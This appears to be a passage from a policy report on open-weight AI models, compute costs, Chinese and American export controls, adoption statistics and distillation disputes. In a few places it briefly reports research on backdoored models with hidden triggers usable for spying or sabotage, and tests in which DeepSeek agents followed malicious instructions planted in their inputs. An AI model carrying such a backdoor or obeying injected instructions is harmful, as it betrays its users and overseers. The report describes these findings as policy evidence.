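A download saves the user the cost of training. For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, the usual formula gives:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

The main training run would need about 6.8 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its V3 model, that would cost about $14 million. If the run accounts for a fifth of the project's compute, the whole project would cost about $70 million before salaries. A user can load the finished model onto one server with eight H200s, which costs about $320,000.

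Inference costs the user as much as it would cost the developer on the same hardware. At $2 an hour each, the 2,900 chips in the earlier example would cost about $50 million a year, more than three times the cost of V4-Pro's main training run. A country that can't buy or rent accelerators could therefore try a large open model but not offer it to its whole population.

Controls on data centre chips can't stop anyone from using a small open-weight model. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three-quarters of downloads.

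Chip controls also affect users indirectly, through the developers whose models they download. The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reports that Moonshot plans to make its next model, Kimi K4, much larger than K3, but would need more of Nvidia's advanced chips to train it. A company in Nairobi that has downloaded K3 can keep using it whatever the American government decides, but American export policy could delay K4.

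### Cheaper products and poorer developers

In April 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens of V4-Pro's output, compared with $30 at OpenAI and $25 at Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). A start-up that used a billion output tokens a month would have paid DeepSeek about $3,500, compared with $25,000 or more at the other two. DeepSeek then made a 75 per cent discount permanent, cutting the price to about 88 cents, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*.

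DeepSeek had blamed V4-Pro's original price on a shortage of advanced compute and expected to lower it once Huawei delivered large numbers of its new Ascend 950 systems, according to Geo News (2026). It cut the price before those deliveries, so it may have been trying to gain market share as well as passing on lower costs.

Cheap models let companies with little money build products that would once have required a large budget, and they save rich companies money too. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the programming start-up Cursor had used a Kimi model to help build its own coding agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash gave Kimi its simpler tasks. 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, cites an estimate by the bank UBS that about 60 per cent of companies limit their AI spending in some way. One method is to send easy requests to a cheap model and only difficult ones to an expensive one.

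Free weights don't always lead to low prices. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, more than half of Anthropic's April price. Anyone who runs a free model also has to pay for compute, which has become more expensive. Yicai Global reports that Amazon, Microsoft and some large Chinese cloud providers have raised their prices for model access by as much as 463 per cent.

Open release can make capital more important for developers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can sell access to that model, and developers of closed models have to compete with those companies' prices. Both kinds of developer may earn less from each model and need more money from investors to train the next one. Limits on foreign investment therefore do less harm to a start-up that builds a product on Alibaba's Qwen than to one that wants to train a rival to Qwen.

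### Published methods and private experience

When AI developers publish their methods, engineers at competing companies in any country can learn from them. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a method of adjusting a model's weights during training. Outside researchers introduced Muon in 2024, and Moonshot adapted it for large models. Moonshot's K3, in turn, uses a version of a memory-saving technique that DeepSeek published in 2024.

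A published model can also help produce training data. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early data for refining its own model, Inkling.

Engineers who adapt an open model gain experience with the later stages of training, but they don't learn how to fix a failing training run on thousands of chips. The people who have done that still work for the developer. DeepSeek's publications may make its engineers more attractive to foreign employers, because their names appear on the papers, and that gives Beijing another reason to restrict their travel.

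### Why Chinese companies publish

Moonshot stopped accepting new Kimi subscribers within days of launching K3. TechNode (2026) reports that requests in the first 48 hours had pushed Moonshot's computing cluster close to capacity. Once Moonshot published the weights about a week later, other companies could offer K3 on their own chips.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, describes this advantage in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. He says a developer that publishes its model can "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built. He expected American platforms such as Databricks to offer K3. American data centres can then serve customers Moonshot lacks the chips to handle, and Moonshot doesn't need an export licence for those chips.

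Moonshot gives up some revenue for this reach. It limits the loss by selling its own subscriptions and requiring the largest hosts to sign an agreement. It also sold K3 as a closed service for about ten days before publishing the weights.

Chan acknowledges that a shortage of chips doesn't fully explain why companies release open-weight models. Meta published its Llama models while owning more accelerators than almost any other company. Open release suits a developer that is behind, because few customers will pay much for its closed model when a better one is available, but many will try a free one. Some companies also earn money from related products. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud computing, and Webster suggests that Qwen users may bring more business to Chinese cloud providers.

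If chip shortages were the main reason for publishing model weights, developers with plenty of compute should publish less. Alibaba's recent move towards closed models fits that prediction, but Alibaba may instead have wanted more revenue, so the move doesn't settle the question.

### How many people use Chinese models

Most adoption data show where a model's developer is based, not where its users are. The table combines figures from Lambert and Brand with figures from two other sources. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) covers traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) studies scientific papers.

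| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, November 2023 to March 2026 | Chinese models 1.15 billion, American 723 million, European 163 million | Includes automated and repeated downloads |
| New models adapted from earlier ones, February 2026 | 70% based on Chinese models | Includes models with as few as six downloads |
| OpenRouter, week to 22 November 2026 | Of 210 trillion tokens, six leading Chinese models handled 111 trillion and three American ones 19 trillion | Leaves out developers' own services and counts cheap and expensive tokens equally |
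| Papers that used one family of models, January to June 2026 | Chinese open-weight models in 37% of papers from Chinese institutions and 9% of those with no known link to China | Covers only research, some of it done in 2025 |

Download counts can exaggerate the use of small models relative to large ones. Hugging Face counts a download each time a program fetches a model's files for an automated test, but a cloud company may download a large model once and serve it to a million people.

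The totals also depend on which models the count includes. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models had 56 per cent of downloads, while Hugging Face put their share at 41 per cent in its spring 2026 report. Hugging Face later reported more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, according to Zhang (2026) in the state-run *Global Times* article *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*. That is about 500 million a month, over three times the number Lambert and Brand counted in February. Use may have grown quickly, but a different counting method probably explains part of the jump.

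Chinese models also aren't the most downloaded in every size range. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, about six times as many as any other model with 100 to 250 billion parameters.

OpenRouter is closer to actual use, but its users are free to switch between models and may care more about price than most customers do. The most popular model in the November ranking was one of DeepSeek's cheap "Flash" versions. A country can lead in tokens and still trail far behind in revenue. At the $0.28 per million output tokens that DeepSeek charged for V4-Flash in April, the Chinese models' 111 trillion tokens would have cost about $31 million. At Anthropic's $25, the American models' 19 trillion would have cost $480 million. Both amounts are too high, because most tokens are input, which costs less, and some of the American models may be cheap too.

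Dunivin's study is the best evidence on where the users are. It searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of AI models, then used trained classifiers to separate models that researchers had used from those they had only mentioned. To avoid counting every model in a comparison, it looked at papers that used a single model family. After adjustment for date and field, 18.5 per cent of such papers with no known link to China used a non-Chinese open-weight model, and 9.2 per cent used a Chinese one. Most of the rest used closed models.

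The study casts doubt on the idea that the whole world has switched to Chinese models, because much of the growth in their use in research has come from researchers in China. It doesn't cover businesses, where price may matter more.

### Whether adoption gives China influence

If a Brazilian company runs Qwen on its own servers, Alibaba can't read the company's data or turn off the model. Published weights therefore don't give China either of the two kinds of power Farrell and Newman describe, which are watching a network and cutting others off from it. A company that uses DeepSeek's own online service is exposed to both.

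Users of downloaded Chinese models still depend on China for new versions. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes anxiety among start-ups and research institutions after Beijing proposed new export controls in October. If releases stopped, users could keep the models they have, but those would gradually become outdated.

How much leverage this gives Beijing depends on the alternatives. Lambert and Brand note that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people tend to choose the best open model. For the same reason, they switch quickly. In January 2025 Meta's models handled 37.4 per cent of the traffic that OpenRouter reported for the most popular open models, but by August they had dropped out of those rankings. If China stopped publishing, many users could probably move to a slightly weaker American model within months.

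Switching models is harder for a company that has adapted one to its own needs, since it may have to repeat that work. Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new adapted models in early 2026, although Meta had released few models in the previous year.

Chinese models also carry some political influence. Webster notes that their weights contain a degree of political discipline on release. A model may therefore avoid certain topics wherever it runs, though users can reduce this with further training.

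James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warns in Scientific American that users may not know what a model contains or whether it sends their data back to the developer. Weights are only numbers and can't send data anywhere, but software that connects a model to the internet could. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that training can also hide harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A government might use such behaviour for spying or sabotage, but it would be a poor bargaining tool because users would look for a replacement as soon as they learned of the threat.

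China might gain more leverage from the products it sells alongside its models. Tan (2026) argues in *China wants the world to use its AI* that wider adoption could open markets for Chinese chips, cloud services and AI infrastructure. A country that bought Huawei accelerators to run Qwen would depend on China for replacements and upgrades. But Huawei can't yet make enough accelerators for customers at home, so China has few to export.

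### Other sources of leverage

Once capable models are free, people, money and chips are the main things a government can still withhold from someone who wants to build a new model. It can also refuse access to the best closed models, or to machines and materials further up the supply chain.

In June 2026, according to Tan, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. It later eased the limits on Fable, but in July Mythos was still available only to selected American organisations. Shen (2026) explains that Mythos can find and exploit weaknesses in software without human help. K3 was much weaker than the best American models in the British and American tests of these skills. A foreign bank that wants to find flaws in its systems before attackers do therefore can't get equally good help from a model it can download.

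Washington can deny other countries access to closed models without restricting chips or researchers, but the effect is temporary. If open models are about half a year behind, a country that can't use a closed model will have to wait roughly that long for a free one with similar abilities. The United States can keep its advantage only while American developers keep producing better models, which takes people, money and chips.

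Chip-making equipment, which no downloaded model can replace, could count as part of the chip lever, but the United States shares control of it with other governments. The Netherlands can stop ASML from selling lithography machines to China even if Washington allows Nvidia to sell finished accelerators there. The effects of equipment controls also last longer. Nvidia can resume shipments soon after a ban ends, while a factory that gets a new machine may need years to produce large numbers of chips with it.

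Rare earths give China leverage from outside the AI industry, which helped it get the American affiliates rule suspended in 2025. Tan reports that China has since restricted exports to more foreign companies, including American rare earth firms. American manufacturers need these materials whether or not they use Chinese AI, so publishing a model doesn't weaken this leverage.

Energy matters much more for training than for running a downloaded model. At two kilowatts each, the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for K3 would use 128 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. Many countries can supply that, but few can supply several gigawatts at one site. The Gulf states can therefore use their energy to attract data centres, though they can't easily use it to coerce a country that generates its own electricity.

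Technical standards have given China little leverage so far. Nearly 30 countries have joined its new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Beijing hopes will help set standards. But companies often set the standards that matter most to programmers. Moonshot designed its K3 service to accept requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so customers can switch between American models and K3 with few changes to their programs.

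## Government controls on the models themselves

On 16 October 2026 China published a draft that would put its largest AI models under export control. The United States had adopted a similar rule in January 2025, for closed models only, but dropped it before companies had to comply. Both governments treated openly published weights less strictly than weights a company keeps private.

### China's draft catalogue

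China has a catalogue of technologies whose export it controls. Nobody may export those on the prohibited list, and companies need a licence to export those on the restricted list. In Announcement No. 48, the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry propose 40 additions to the catalogue. Twenty-three concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and the rest concern medicine and solar power.

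The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the draft would, for example, prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find weaknesses in software. The two are closely related, since an attacker has to find a weakness before writing code that exploits it. But defenders also need to find weaknesses, which may be why the ministries would allow the second kind of technology to be exported under licence.

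The draft's treatment of a model would depend partly on its training data. It would prohibit exports of models trained on "core data", which Chinese law defines as data bearing on national security, the lifelines of the economy and other major public interests. It would restrict models trained on "important data", a broader and less sensitive class. These rules would apply regardless of a model's size. Even a small model can repeat parts of its training text, so a foreigner with the weights might be able to extract secrets.

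Models trained on ordinary data would become restricted if they are large or capable enough. Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese magazine, reports three criteria and explains that a model has to meet only one:

- at least 10²⁶ operations of computation
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- capabilities that rank among the top ten in the world

The draft doesn't name any models, but Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, points out that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters. The computation criterion is much harder to meet. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual formula it would have reached the limit only with this many tokens of training text:

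10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

That is almost five times as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. V4-Pro took about a tenth of 10²⁶ operations to train and has 1.6 trillion parameters. It falls below both numerical limits, but Rong places it in the world's top ten. The ranking criterion therefore covers strong models that are too small to meet the other two. It is also the hardest for a company to apply, because a model's rank depends on the choice of tests and on what competitors have just released.

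The draft has separate criteria for agents. According to Rong, one covers planning technology that can divide a job into at least 20 subtasks and complete at least 90 per cent of them. Another covers systems in which at least 60 agents work together. The draft would prohibit exports of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It would also restrict technology for clusters of 10,000 or more accelerators. The restrictions would extend to the design of some AI and memory chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Huawei could still sell finished accelerators abroad.

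### What counts as an export

The spokesperson's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who sends questions to a model in Hangzhou receives answers but not the model, so the draft doesn't treat the service as a technology export. The table applies the test to a model that meets one of the three criteria and was trained on ordinary data.

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
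|---|---|
| Offers the model through an API, app, website or online software | No export licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No export licence |
| Published the weights before the new rules | Exempt, as technology already in the public domain |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | Can get an automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Can get an automatic licence |
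| Installs an unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Sells the rights to an unpublished model to a foreign company | Ordinary licence |

The ministry says an automatic licence lets a company export almost as soon as it files the paperwork. Oddly, a company would then find it easier to publish its weights for everyone than to install them for a single bank in Riyadh, even though the bank could download the published weights.

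The ministries may accept this because open models have won Chinese companies users abroad and the government has promised to support openness. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, presents the draft as limiting technology exports without stopping them. It says officials consulted leading companies and changed some of the technical limits in response.

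Even if licences are granted automatically, once companies have to apply for one before each major release, the government can delay or refuse the next application without first having to create a procedure. The draft therefore gives Beijing the power to restrict open models, which it can leave unused for years.

Yuyuan Tantian also contrasts the catalogue with American rules that treat countries differently. This contrast is only partly fair because, although the catalogue applies to every destination, the ministry promises extra help for exports among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China founded. A country outside the organization could face a slower process for the same technology.

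### Registration since 16 October

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. A separate duty to register exports began on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. The ministries may give companies little warning of that date. They published their last revision, Announcement No. 28 of July 2025, more than five months after the previous consultation ended, and it took effect the same day.

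A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases. On the form, the company lists the exporter, recipient, destination, purpose and expected price. The duty also covers exports that were under way on 16 October, so a company couldn't avoid registering by signing a contract just before that date.

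Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The announcement sets no waiting period for registration and no procedure for refusing it, so registering is closer to giving notice than to applying for permission. Officials learn from it what is about to leave the country and have time to intervene under other laws.

DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies known to have registered. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) translates Yuyuan Tantian as saying that they "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The original Chinese makes the weaker claim that they completed the registration formalities and then completed the open release and the licensing for use abroad. The announcement does not make registration a lasting right.

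Registration allows the two companies to make the transfers they reported without breaking the temporary rule. They will generally need a new entry for each later export, because the announcement allows one form to cover several technologies only if they are going to the same recipient at the same time. Registration also didn't open foreign markets to the companies. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models.

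### Publishing a model above the threshold

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to publish the weights of a model it has trained with 2.4 trillion parameters. Once the draft is in force, the company first has to check the training data. If the data include core data, it can't lawfully publish the model. If it used only ordinary text and code, it moves on to the other criteria, and the model's size is enough to make it restricted. Any agent software the company plans to publish with the model needs a separate check.

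While the temporary rule lasts, the company should register before it uploads anything. Publishing weights under an open licence lets people abroad use them, so it probably counts as licensing technology for use abroad. The experience of DeepSeek and MiniMax supports this reading. The registration form is better suited to a sale to one known buyer than to a download open to anyone, so the company may have to ask the ministry what to enter as the recipient and the price.

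After the revised catalogue takes effect, the company would apply for an automatic licence instead. If it also wanted to install an unpublished version for the bank in Riyadh, it would need an ordinary licence. China's rules on technology trade give officials 30 working days to decide whether to allow the export. If they approve, the company can sign the contract and then apply for the licence, which can take another 15 working days. Even without delays, official review could take about nine weeks, which is a long time for a model that may fall behind within half a year.

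If the company also offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, rules from 2023 generally require it to pass a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration. Those rules concern what the service tells Chinese users and are separate from the export catalogue, which concerns what foreigners can take out of China.

Once the company has uploaded the weights, the state has no control over copies abroad, but it still has power over the company and its staff. Officials can order the company to remove the files from its own pages and can hold back its next model. They can require a licence before its engineers share unpublished methods with the bank. If the company broke the export rules, officials may also be able to use Order 841 to stop those responsible from leaving China. An exit ban may worry a founder more than a fine, especially since a free release earns little money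 directly.

The draft also makes it harder for founders to do what Manus did. A founder who moves to Singapore can no longer argue as easily that an agent falls outside the export rules because it works in English. Rong describes the July regulation on outbound investment as controlling a company's people and shares, while the catalogue specifies which technologies the state wants to protect.

### The American rule on closed weights

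The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made the United States the first country to control model weights in this way. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold China later chose. Companies based in the United States or one of 18 close allies would have been exempt for many transfers. Most other recipients would have needed a licence and faced a presumption of denial.

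The rule exempted open-weight models. BIS argued that the best of them were weaker than the best closed models and that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. The rule also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one. A Chinese company could therefore have weakened the American control by publishing the weights of a very strong model.

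An American developer could also have escaped the control by publishing its weights, because American export law generally doesn't cover published information. Few developers would give away their most valuable product to avoid needing a licence. The rule would mainly have affected where companies could store closed weights and how well they had to protect them from theft.

The Trump administration never enforced the rule. The nearest remaining control is the H200 rule's condition on transferring weights trained on licensed chips, but it has had little opportunity to apply because Nvidia has stopped shipping chips under that rule.

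Washington has since focused on controlling the inputs to AI models. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with China and robustly enforcing controls on "chips and compute", and predicts a path between the two.

### Chinese models in American government offices

The US government can decide which AI models its own staff use, though it can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. Early in 2025 the Navy told its personnel to avoid DeepSeek, and Texas became the first state to ban it from government devices. Other agencies and states followed. In December 2025 Congress directed the Pentagon to rid its systems of AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. A bill called the No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would bar most federal agencies from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North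 Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research.

These bans address more than the risk of exposing data through DeepSeek's online service. Downloading a model avoids that risk, but the model may still be easier to misuse. In September 2025 CAISI tested agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 and found them 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. An attacker could exploit that weakness even if DeepSeek had no bad intentions. R1-0528 is now an old model, and the result is a good reason to test its successors but doesn't show that they have the same fault.

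A ban on government use has little downside as long as agencies can buy good American models. It also has some effect outside government, because a software company that sells to the Pentagon may find it simpler to avoid DeepSeek in all its products. It does not affect start-ups that sell only to private customers, which are the American companies most attracted to cheap Chinese models.

### Proposals on open models

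In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a much broader bill, which would ban importing AI technology from China or exporting it there. Read literally, the bill could make downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime. The ban would be hard to enforce against individuals, who can get a copy from a site in any country. It could still deter large companies, which have lawyers and auditors and can't easily hide their use of the model in a popular product.

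A ban on publishing American weights would also face a constitutional objection. In the 1990s, U.S. export rules treated encryption software as a weapon, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his code. Two courts agreed that source code was protected speech before the government relaxed its rules. Nobody knows whether courts would protect weights too. The government would have a better case than it had against Bernstein, because people can learn from reading source code but not from reading a trillion numbers.

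Federal policy has favoured open models so far. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, recommended monitoring open models for dangerous capabilities but not restricting them yet. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish more open models, partly so that other countries would not build on Chinese ones. This policy depends on companies such as Nvidia being willing to pay to develop models they give away.

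The main argument for restricting the release of model weights is that a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain it to comply. A company that keeps the weights private can monitor requests and close accounts. The argument gets stronger as open models become more capable in hacking or biology, but an American restriction wouldn't apply to the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open models.

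### Who may use the strongest closed models

American companies decided which countries could use their models before the government did. OpenAI has never offered its services in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking programmers there who had been using them anyway. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore lost access, although no American law required this. The government also restricted access in June 2026, when, as Tan reported, it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models.

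A company can enforce access limits only to the extent that it knows who its customers are. A user in Shanghai can connect through a server in Tokyo or buy access from a reseller who opened accounts under other names. Since 2025 OpenAI has required some business customers to verify their identity with a government-issued ID before using its most advanced models. This makes false accounts more expensive, but a reseller can still pay someone with a valid passport to open one.

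Each restriction also has a downside for the country that imposes it. A bank in Jakarta that loses access to an American model overnight has a reason to choose a slightly weaker one that it can download and keep. Even if Washington lifts the ban after a few weeks, the ban may still influence that decision, because the bank has learned that it could lose access again.

### The dispute over distillation

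Limits on access are partly meant to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and many open licences allow anyone to do the same.

The dispute over distillation concerns closed models whose terms forbid customers from using the outputs to build competing models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and in February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that the attempts were continuing. That month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

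If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be:

16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

At $25 per million, these tokens would have cost about $800,000. They equal about a thousandth of the text used to train DeepSeek's V4-Pro, too little to have replaced the main training run. But they could have helped a great deal in the later stages, when a developer needs a much smaller set of good examples of reasoning, programming and tool use. Distillation of this kind saves a company some expensive skilled work, but it still needs a strong model to start from.

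Anthropic's figures come from its own records, which outsiders can't check, and the company benefits commercially if governments act against its competitors. The Reuters review of Chinese documents gives independent evidence that distilling American models is common in China, but it doesn't show how many developers broke a service's terms to do it.

The Chinese government has rejected the accusations. In 2025 DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible, since such text is now common online, but it doesn't explain the thousands of false accounts. Critics in China and elsewhere also accuse American companies of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on books and websites without asking the authors. The comparison has some moral force, but the legal claims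 differ, since authors rely mainly on copyright, while OpenAI and Anthropic rely largely on contracts that their customers accepted.

Contracts are a weak defence against a company in another country that signed up under a false name, so the American companies have relied on technical measures. OpenAI shows users a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, which would be better training material. Anthropic looks for and closes groups of accounts that send large numbers of similar requests, and shares its findings with other developers. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese organisations of distilling American models on an industrial scale and offered to share information with the companies.

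None of these measures can stop distillation completely, because a customer has to see an answer to use it. A company can make copying slower and more expensive, but hiding too much or suspecting too many accounts also makes its product worse for honest customers.

### Once the weights are public

In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but people kept sharing them directly with one another. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within a day because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Users had already downloaded the weights, and some uploaded them elsewhere.

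A government has powers that neither company had, but it would have faced the same problem. It can order websites under its jurisdiction to delete a file and punish companies that use the model openly, but it can't find the copies on private computers or in countries that don't cooperate. An order to stop distributing Kimi K3 would make the model harder for new users to find but wouldn't take it away from existing users.

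China's registration rule, the abandoned American control on weights and the limits on closed models all work only while the developer has sole possession of the model. A government that wants to stop a release has to act before the developer uploads the weights, when it may not know what the model can do. If it waits until people abroad have found a dangerous use for the model, it can't recall the weights and can only delay the successor.
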